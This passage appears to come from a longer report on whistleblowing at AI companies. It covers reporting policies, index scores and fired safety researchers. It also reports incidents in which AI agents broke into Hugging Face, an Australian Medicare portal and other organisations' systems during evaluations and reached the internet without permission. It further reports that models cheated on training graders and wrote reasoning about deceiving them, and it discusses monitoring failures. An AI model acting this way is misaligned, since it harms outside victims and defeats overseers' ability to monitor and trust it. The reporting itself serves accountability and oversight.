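OpenAI's 2026 policy separates misconduct from AI safety concerns, which matters to the engineer in the water-treatment example. OpenAI conducts fact-finding and interviews if a misconduct report contains a credible allegation that someone broke a law or company policy. It aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days.

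If the engineer raises an AI safety concern, the Compliance team consults experts and asks whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation, and the policy sets no deadline for it. Compliance can pass the concern to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but it can also conclude that the release was a business decision made by the appropriate people. If senior managers already know about the one-in-twenty failure rate and decided to release the model anyway, the review could end there.

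She would do better to report misconduct, because the policy's definition includes intentional violations of OpenAI's own AI safety policies, and her company's policy requires a fix before release. She might still not get an answer before the release date.

Anthropic's published process is narrower, and employees can use it only to report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic can rewrite. The Future of Life Institute criticised the company for weakening its commitment to pause development in the 2026 version. After a change like that, employees may no longer be able to report a decision that would once have been a breach. Anthropic told the institute in 2025 that it also covers credible safety concerns that involve no breach of a specific policy, but outsiders cannot check how it does so.

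None of this necessarily gives an employee a claim in court. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI warned that an internal policy creates an enforceable right only if it says so and the employment contract does not disclaim it. If the engineer's company fired her for a report that its policy protected, she would probably still need to rely on a statute like those described earlier.

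### Measured against the letter

The companies have gone furthest on non-disparagement agreements. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had none except where an employee had agreed to a mutual one, though its confidentiality clauses "could impact some forms of public disclosure". Google DeepMind said its clauses limited only public disclosure. Anthropic said its agreements contain no clauses that could deter someone from disclosing a safety concern, which is a very broad claim for a company with so much confidential research.

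Meta scored zero on whether it states that such agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing, and the index's reviewers criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Transformer reports that Meta used an arbitration clause to bar Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, from promoting her critical book about the company. Her case did not concern AI safety, but Meta's AI staff could reasonably take it as a warning.

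Anonymous reporting is now common, but not quite in the form the signatories requested. OpenAI says that it cannot access the metadata of an Integrity Line report, and Anthropic uses an outside provider, NAVEX. Employees still have to trust the company's account of how the system works, and the reports go to company staff. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that employees could report to an "external/independent third party", but they did not say whether that party had the AI expertise the signatories wanted or could do more than pass the report back to the company.

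Employees can report to regulators more easily. Under OpenAI's 2026 policy, they are always free to report to outside authorities, including Congress, without notifying the company first. The policy names California's Attorney General as a recipient for reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues.

The companies have conceded least on speaking to the public. OpenAI's policy lists media leaks as misconduct and asks employees to report misconduct. If an employee told a newspaper about a danger that the board had ignored, colleagues could therefore report her through the same Integrity Line she was supposed to use. In an appendix for staff in the European Union, OpenAI acknowledges that the law may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances: when nobody acts on an earlier report in time, when the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or when the employee reasonably fears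 retaliation or the destruction of evidence. These terms, which OpenAI does not offer its staff in California, are close to the letter's conditional right to go public, with legal deadlines added.

OpenAI's survey answer suggested broader protection. Asked whether its policy protected disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, journalists and civil-society groups when internal channels failed, OpenAI chose "Full" but added a note that mentioned only government agencies. Google DeepMind also chose "Full", without a note, but it has not published its policy, so outsiders cannot compare the policy with its answer.

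By the letter's own test of adequacy, most of these processes fall short, so the signatories would presumably say that employees remain free to go public. None of the companies has accepted this in its published documents.

### Reports about the people in charge

An internal channel is least useful when the report concerns the person who controls it. Transformer criticised OpenAI's 2024 policy for routing reports through the legal team, which would also defend the company against the whistleblower. The 2026 version gives the central role to Compliance, which AIWI counted as progress. But AIWI found no clear guarantee that Compliance is independent of the legal department or the executives, no right of appeal and no separate process for reports about senior leaders. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before assigning a misconduct report and may notify the board's Audit Committee if the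 allegations are serious. The investigator then agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate manager", and it is unclear who that would be if the report concerned the chief executive.

At Anthropic, reports normally go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan in December 2025, and reports about him go to the company's president. The index still gives Anthropic zero out of ten for a separate channel covering senior executives. Google DeepMind receives full marks, based on its survey response.

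Under Meta's planned AI rules, every report would reach the Chief AI Officer, the internal governance function and the Director of Alignment and Risk. An employee with a complaint about the Chief AI Officer would have a reason not to use that route.

### The campaign for publication

AIWI launched a campaign in July 2025 to get AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, with more than 35 signatories, including academics and former AI company employees. Its open call, *AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, sets out levels of openness. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than that it has a policy. At Level 1, it publishes the policy in enough detail for outsiders to judge it. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, how many were anonymous and what happened to the people who made them.

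The campaigners argue that a reporting policy contains no trade secrets, so publishing one does not hurt a company competitively. This is a good answer to the companies' usual objection, at least for the policies themselves. The campaigners also point to other industries. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54 percent published statistics about whistleblowing cases.

Another argument concerns retaliation. AIWI says that 95 percent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had reported internally first. Most whistleblowers start inside the company, and an employer rarely retaliates over a confidential SEC report it doesn't know about, so the figure does not show that internal reporting is that much more dangerous. But it does support AIWI's advice that insiders consult an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern internally.

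OpenAI discussed AIWI's criticisms with the group, though it said it was already revising its policy. One company, which AIWI's founder Karl Koch declined to name, sent the group a cease-and-desist letter. Meta and Alphabet did not reply when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies.

Anthropic published its whistleblower policy five months after the campaign began. AIWI said Anthropic was the first major AI company to do so without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That probably overstates how voluntary the decision was. California had already enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel, and the EU's code of practice for AI developers recommends making whistleblower policies readily available to staff. But neither the law nor the code required Anthropic to publish its policy.

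In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still counted only two of nine companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, as having published a policy, and neither had reached Level 2.

### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute scored each company's policy from zero to ten on 29 criteria for its index. It took most of the criteria from the international standard ISO 37002, guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce and the EU's whistleblowing directive, and added some specific to AI. It used public documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026, and gave zero where it had no information. The scores below are averages for each group of criteria.

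| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI-specific provisions | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Alibaba and the French developer Mistral scored 0.5, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero. Meta earned its two points for governance by training staff. Every company received zero for measuring whether its system works.

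The gap between the top three is too small to mean much, and some individual scores are doubtful. OpenAI received zero for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy says the Integrity Line lets the company communicate with a reporter "while maintaining your anonymity". It also received ten for having a separate channel for reports about senior executives, but AIWI could not find such a channel in the same policy. Correcting the first score to ten would raise OpenAI's total to about 5.6, and also cutting the second to zero would bring it back to 5.4.

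Google's place near the top depends heavily on information it gave the institute privately. AIWI cites a separate evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands in which Google ranked among the bottom three. In the 2025 survey, Google DeepMind said it acknowledged reports within seven days and gave a final outcome within 90 days. The 2026 index gives Google zero for acknowledging reports within seven days and two out of ten for reporting back within three months, and does not explain the difference.

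AIWI checked OpenAI's 2026 policy against its own 13 recommendations and gave no numerical score. It judged that the policy at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical, and called the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer. The Future of Life Institute ranks OpenAI third largely because it also credits Google for what the company says about its unpublished policies.

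The institute also asked seven outside experts to grade each company on governance and accountability, a category that includes its corporate structure and its record with whistleblowers. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-minus, Meta a D-plus and xAI an F. One of the seven was Stuart Russell, who had endorsed the 2024 letter. The reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta fell short of their policies.

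## Are employees the first to see dangerous model behaviour?

The signatories of the "right to warn" letter assumed that employees see the dangers of AI systems before outsiders do. The events of 2026 only partly support this assumption. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives about poor monitoring of new models months before those models attacked other organisations. The attacks themselves came to light in other ways. The victim's detection software picked up one intrusion, and OpenAI found another weeks later by searching old records.

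### What only staff can see

Companies work on a model for months before customers can use it. During that time, normally only people inside the company can see its training runs, test results and behaviour in internal use. In the water-treatment example, nobody outside could measure the one-in-twenty failure rate until after the release, when the dangerous instructions would already be available to the public.

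Some models never reach the public. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved two OpenAI models and was driven mainly by a research model that only staff could use, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The security news site CyberScoop reported that the behaviour behind the break-in had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. During that time, customers and regulators had no obvious way to observe it.

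The same model may behave more safely for customers than for employees. After the break-in, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to compromise computer infrastructure during a cybersecurity test. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the company added the software and standing instructions that surround a model in ChatGPT. A behaviour that research staff see every week might therefore almost never appear in a customer's conversation.

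The table compares the people and systems that might observe a danger first.

| Possible observer | What is open to them | When |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Training runs, test results, internal models, and how well the company monitors them | From the start, if someone looks |
| Automated monitors | Activity that their designers chose to record and flag | Within minutes, or months later if staff search old records |
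| Outside evaluators | The models and records that the company shares | When the company invites them |
| Regulators | What companies, victims and insiders report | After a report |
| Users | The released product, with its safeguards | After release |
| Victims | Effects on their own systems | During or after the event, if they detect it |

Employees have the widest and earliest access to models, but that doesn't mean that anyone checks for dangerous behaviour. In its review after the break-in, OpenAI found that its models had cheated more and more over the training runs that contributed to the incident. The models' written reasoning openly described trying to deceive the software that graded them. An employee could have read those passages at the time, but the review covered millions of records, too many for any team to read by hand.

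Automated monitors can cover that volume if the company applies them in the right place. OpenAI already had a system that reviews what models do in its products. When OpenAI ran it on some records from the Hugging Face incident, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions.

Outside evaluators depend on the company for access. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. They wrote 91 pages on that week. The warning signs that OpenAI staff had seen in May and June were outside the period they were asked to analyse, so the public knows about those signs mainly from OpenAI's own report.

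Regulators usually find out even later. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents. By then OpenAI had publicly linked its own models to the attack.

Employees are much better placed to notice weak safeguards than harmful events. An engineer learns through her ordinary work that nobody is watching a test, or that the schedule leaves no time for a fix. Outsiders rarely know this, and monitoring software can't detect that a company has too little monitoring. Noticing a harmful event means checking the right record at the right time, perhaps one run among billions in the middle of the night. Software is better at that, and so are victims, who only need to watch their own systems.

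An employee who has seen a model break into a hospital's network can show an investigator the record. If she has seen only that nobody would notice such a break-in, her report is a prediction, which is much easier to dismiss.

### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

All the incidents below involved agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When others learned of it |
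|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, through automated detection, by 16 July | OpenAI recognised its own agents on 20 July |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | OpenAI, in a search of old records, by 12 August | The Australian agency read OpenAI's email on 11 September |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | Not publicly established | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July |
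| OpenAI agent breaches a New South Wales government system | Around the start of October | OpenAI, through real-time monitoring | OpenAI told the state government within 48 hours |

#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face noticed the attack within days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the detection to a system that uses an AI model to sort security signals from routine activity. The company then used AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. It concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole intrusion, but did not know which model was involved. It reported the attack to the police.

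OpenAI did not recognise its own agents in that description. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July. On 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside the company's own systems, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. When they told Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack.

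OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to identify it, even though the attackers were its own models and the records were on its own computers. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, OpenAI might still have found the stolen credentials and traced them back to the attack, but it would have had no public report to compare them with.

Employees had seen earlier signs, though. About a month before 27 June, an internal team observed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and the on-call staff who traced it to agents decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The attack came two weeks later. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

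This case supports the claim that employees see danger first fairly well, because the team had about six weeks' notice of the behaviour that led to the attack. But legal protection would have helped only if someone on that team, or on call on 27 June, thought the signs were serious and was afraid to insist. If they misjudged the signs, a rule that such alerts automatically stop an evaluation would have helped more than any whistleblower law.

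#### The Medicare portal

The Australian case took much longer to surface. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine *Information Age*, reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Early on the morning of 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into the portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

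Nobody noticed at the time when an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government health portal. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, during a review of old training and testing incidents that it began after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Its security team had recorded the case internally by 12 August. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, had not detected the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

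At a parliamentary hearing in October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not emailed the agency (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). The Australian public would probably never have learned of the breach from the victim, as it could have in the Hugging Face case. Whether victims detect a breach depends on how carefully they watch their systems, and a statistics portal with little sensitive data may get less attention than a technology company's production servers.

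The email did not go out until 10 September, 84 days after the breach. For the first 55 days, as far as the documents show, nobody knew about the breach. For the remaining 29, people at OpenAI knew that one of its agents had broken into a foreign government's system, while that government was unaware. If an employee had told Australian officials on 13 August, they would have known four weeks earlier. After an internal discovery, employees may be the only people who know, which is a stronger reason to protect them than the idea that they witness events as they happen.

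Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it had since learned to report even partial information. The notice was then slow to reach the right people in Canberra. OpenAI had sent it to an address for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day. They opened the email on the afternoon of 11 September and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the government's cyber security coordinators heard of the incident nine days after the email.

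Other outsiders who followed OpenAI's public statements would not have learned of the Australian case either. On 16 September, the company published a framework for disclosing cases of misaligned behaviour, along with six reports. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* noted that the Australian case did not appear to be among them. The framework puts incidents that affect other organisations on a slower track, partly for security reasons. This is sensible when publication would expose an unrepaired weakness, but it also means that cases with outside victims can stay private for longer than others.

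The search that uncovered the Medicare breach is continuing. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. It was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 million gigabytes of data, with AI models doing much of the work. If nobody noticed a breach at the time, the first sign may now be a record that one model finds in another's history and an employee then has to confirm.

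#### Anthropic and New South Wales

Anthropic's case is harder to classify. On 30 July, ten days after OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, and that the problem dated back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The New York Times wrote that Anthropic, Google and Meta had all revealed attacks that their models carried out without the companies' knowledge.

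If that is right, no responsible employee at Anthropic was watching as the breaches happened. They could have been discovered through an internal search, a victim's complaint or an employee who noticed something odd, and the timing suggests an internal search. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that after Hugging Face it had checked "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for similar breaches of Australian government websites and found none, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. But that search was for Australian cases and doesn't establish how Anthropic found the three earlier breaches. The case shows that breaches can go undisclosed for three months, but it provides little evidence about who is likely to see them first.

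The New South Wales case is the only one in which the company noticed quickly. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that an alarm goes off if they interact with the internet in unauthorised ways. The alarm let the company warn the state government within 48 hours, compared with 84 days for the Medicare portal.

As monitoring like this improves, employees are less likely to be the first to learn of a break-in, but it is not yet dependable. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past new safeguards and reached the internet, and a retrospective review found other cases that had gone undetected. Staff also have to act on an alarm, and on 27 June they let the evaluation continue.

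### The warnings that executives dismissed

The best evidence that employees see weak safeguards early is a New York Times article of 29 September 2026, whose reporters saw two employees' emails. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said the company added no security measures in response.

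Their emails were part of a longer dispute. Two OpenAI employees told the newspaper that staff had spent months raising concerns about testing, including the lack of monitoring. Staff had also asked about vulnerabilities in the kind of software the company used to manage day-to-day safety. The two said managers brushed the questions aside or acted too slowly each time. Employees said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved.

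OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company was committed to safety, took reports and concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He added that OpenAI recognised "a need to move faster" on security, had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing. In the reply the newspaper printed, he did not deny that executives had received the warnings or given the answer the employees described.

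The messages are good evidence that the warnings existed and that executives answered them. The claim that nothing changed afterwards is supported only by the employees' accounts. The article discloses that the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, but this is a weak reason to doubt messages that its reporters saw and OpenAI did not dispute.

It is harder to judge how good the warnings were, because the newspaper described the emails without printing them in full. Poor monitoring during tests fairly describes what later went wrong, since OpenAI identified the Hugging Face attack only after the victim had announced it. But staff at fast-growing companies complain about monitoring, and nobody has counted the warnings that came to nothing. A reporter who looks back from a disaster will nearly always find someone who predicted it. To know whether an employee's warning is a reliable sign of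 danger, an outsider would need to know how many similar warnings the same executives received in a year when nothing happened.

OpenAI's formal reporting system might have led to the same answer, because reviewers of a safety concern mainly check who made the decision and how well informed they were. Top executives had heard the objection and chosen to keep to the schedule, so a reviewer could have concluded that the process had worked.

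After the summer's incidents, OpenAI responded differently to a similar concern. On 28 September, it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, because its researchers had raised security concerns. They saw the problem before any customer could. By then the Hugging Face attack was public, and the company had paused training of its most advanced models.

Outsiders sometimes find weak safeguards too, and several told the newspaper that OpenAI had been slow to listen. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron reported a way into OpenAI's systems that could have exposed employees' internal messages. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths, but later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, the non-profit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that could have exposed users' private chats. Patrick Wardle, one of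 its researchers, said the report made no progress until he contacted friends at the company and Stuckey directly.

Pusateri said OpenAI acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers reported, which is hard to reconcile with these accounts. Both cases involved ordinary software flaws that an outsider could find by probing OpenAI's products and systems. Hacktron could not have learned by probing that a research team was testing a dangerous model without anyone watching. Employees are still the main source of information about that kind of weakness.

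All of this evidence about dismissed warnings comes from OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign its exit agreement, told the newspaper that "in some sense, this is an OpenAI-specific problem", though he thought other AI companies were not much better. OpenAI also had the most known incidents, which gives its employees more reason to talk to reporters. Staff at other companies may have given similar warnings that never became public.

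### What figures on fraud add

For three decades, fraud investigators have recorded how wrongdoing inside organisations is discovered. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, surveys its members every two years about cases they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

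Tips uncovered 43 percent of the frauds. Internal audit, the next most common method, uncovered 15 percent, while automated transaction monitoring uncovered 3 percent and external audits 2 percent. Tips have come first in every edition since 1996.

Employees provided 55 percent of the tips, customers 21 percent and suppliers 11 percent, while 14 percent were anonymous. The shares add up to more than 100 percent, presumably because some cases had more than one source. Since tips uncovered 43 percent of the frauds, employees' tips seem to have uncovered roughly a quarter of the total, or somewhat more if some of the anonymous tips also came from staff. That is more than any other single group or method uncovered, but about three-quarters of the frauds came to light in some other way.

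There are several reasons not to apply these figures directly to AI. Doing so would suggest that employees are the most important source of warnings and that software and outside inspectors matter very little.

The ACFE defines occupational fraud as using one's job for personal enrichment by deliberately misusing the employer's resources. The employer is the victim and usually wants to know about it. When a company releases a model with a known flaw, or keeps a test going to meet a deadline, people outside the company bear the risk, and the company may benefit from the speed. Managers are therefore more likely to welcome a tip about a colleague's theft than executives are to welcome an email about a problem with their own schedule.

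Colleagues can also recognise fraud from a person's behaviour. In 84 percent of the cases, the fraudster showed at least one of the behavioural warning signs listed by the ACFE, such as refusing to take holidays or being unusually close to a supplier or customer. An AI agent shows no such signs. The evidence of what it did is in computer records. This gives software an advantage that it lacks in fraud cases, which often involve forged paper documents.

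Employees also need time to notice a problem and report it. In the ACFE's data, the median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. The median was also 12 months for frauds detected through tips, but seven months for those detected by automated monitoring. An employee has plenty of time to become suspicious of a colleague who steals for a year. The Hugging Face attack was over in a few days, so even an employee who noticed it on the first day would have had to persuade someone to act before the weekend ended.

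Finally, the sample includes only frauds that somebody detected and a certified examiner then investigated, and the ACFE acknowledges that it does not represent all occupational fraud. The 43 percent is therefore the share of known cases that began with a tip, not the chance that an employee would notice a given fraud. Known AI incidents have the same limitation, since the Australian one entered the record only because OpenAI went looking.

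Because of these differences, fraud is a poor guide to how people discover a model's misbehaviour. It is a better guide to misconduct by managers, such as hiding a test result from the board or lying to a regulator about one. Like an embezzler, a manager who does this has to involve or deceive colleagues over weeks or months. The same might be true of someone attempting a power grab.

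## What has happened to AI employees who raised concerns?

The public usually learns the names of employees who raised concerns only when they leave. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring spoke to reporters anonymously. Some others resigned and then spoke publicly. OpenAI dismissed at least five more between 2024 and 2026, and each time it denied that their concerns were the reason.

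### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He believes OpenAI used the leak as a pretext to fire him for taking security concerns to the board. OpenAI told The New York Times in 2024 that those concerns had not led to his departure.

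Both sides agree that he showed a document to outsiders. They disagree about whether it was sensitive, and whether OpenAI would have fired him for sharing it if he had never gone to the board. The public can't answer either question without seeing the document and the company's internal discussion of it.

In January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, who had objected to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that the company had accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the accusation false, and OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. Even if OpenAI fired her for objecting, she would have a weak claim under the laws described so far, because arguing against a launch isn't protected unless it includes a report of a suspected violation.

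### The three researchers dismissed in October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on OpenAI's safety and alignment teams, which try to make models follow human intentions. All three were particularly interested in the chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper, co-authored by Wang, that urged companies to keep this reasoning readable so that people can check it for signs of misbehaviour.

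Much of what is known about their dismissal comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation, reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing new model designs that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel, and by August he and others had written a similar proposal. He says that he discussed this second proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and that he gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt.

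Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property out of METR's view, while Korbak argued that METR would get too little access. METR then brought in Greenblatt, whom OpenAI would soon suspect of leaking, as a contractor to help analyse the records. Korbak's job put him in regular contact with Greenblatt, and they communicated through OpenAI's own messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app.

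On 1 September, The Information published a story claiming that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", but within weeks the company announced an internal investigation into the leak. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later, on 1 October, OpenAI called the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them.

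The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons. Some of their accounts appear in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, and others in the Journal's investigation.

| | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and his contact with a third party through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are normal security practice | OpenAI had not approved Signal for this, but its use was not the sole reason |
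| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared company intellectual property | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had once needed the access for work and had asked OpenAI to remove it; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not a problem |

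OpenAI has made only general accusations. Its first statement, quoted by Common Dreams on 1 October, accused the researchers of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". In a longer statement on 9 October, printed by The Indian Express (2026), OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and that the company generally keeps employment matters private. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and it later described a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. It has not said publicly what information it accuses them of mishandling or who received it.

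All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies that he was The Information's source. OpenAI gave the researchers no written explanation of what they had mishandled, so their accounts of why they were fired are based on conversations. Neither side has published evidence showing whether any secret left the company.

The podcast host Rob Wiblin argues that the differing reasons, given in simultaneous meetings, suggest a pretext. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a single investigation can find different misconduct by different people, and a company that suspects a leak has an ordinary reason to meet everyone at once, before they can warn each other. The reply to Wang is harder to explain. If OpenAI had no problem with her access to the mailbox, it must have objected to something she did with it, or to something else that she says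 nobody mentioned to her.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that "mishandling information" could describe anything from a pretext to conduct that would force any company to fire someone. He thinks outsiders had good reason to suspect a pretext, given OpenAI's history. He notes that Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly what he had done wrong, and that this made the company look worse. If OpenAI's managers reached the same conclusion, they may have had a reason to say less in 2026 whether or not they had a good case.

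### The letter and the official response

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and three internal bodies that deal with safety and the company's mission. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they denied being the source for The Information's story and said they had dealt with outside parties "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" (top executives).

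They asked OpenAI to keep its September promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers talk openly with outside safety organisations. They also asked for clear rules on such contacts, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". None of their recommendations was about getting their jobs back. OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed with the recommendations, though thezvi observes that OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it meant it.

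Anthropic soon adopted a rule like the one the researchers wanted. In late October it agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices and systems, and said its employees should share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures. Under such a rule, Balesni would have known that the details of new designs were off limits, and Korbak that he could discuss most other things. Around the same time, OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot placing METR and Redwood researchers inside the company. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would end its work with METR. It had not, but METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings that METR could share.

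Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang worried that staff would be too afraid to tell the auditors "what's really going on". If they are right, auditors will learn less from sharing offices with staff. But the evidence is second-hand and comes from people in a dispute with the company. In the same period, some staff were still willing to criticise OpenAI in public. Joshua Achiam, for example, endorsed the central criticism made by a colleague who had just resigned.

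When the Journal first reported the dismissals, Representative Greg Casar of Texas commented, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers." On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted Altman to promise that it would not fire people for sharing safety information. Altman had until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions, but the lawmakers could not compel him to answer without a committee subpoena.

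California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in October. On 16 November he sued the company over the Hugging Face attack, which he blamed on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, and no court has yet ruled on either claim, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Both claims concern unsafe testing and misleading statements about safety, not the dismissals. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major AI developer had found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes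 After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The suit could still help other employees. Until now, they would have struggled to name a law that a badly monitored test might break. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring is unlawful. An engineer who reported similar testing to a state agency could cite the complaint as a reason to believe the testing was illegal, even if a court later rejected the state's argument.

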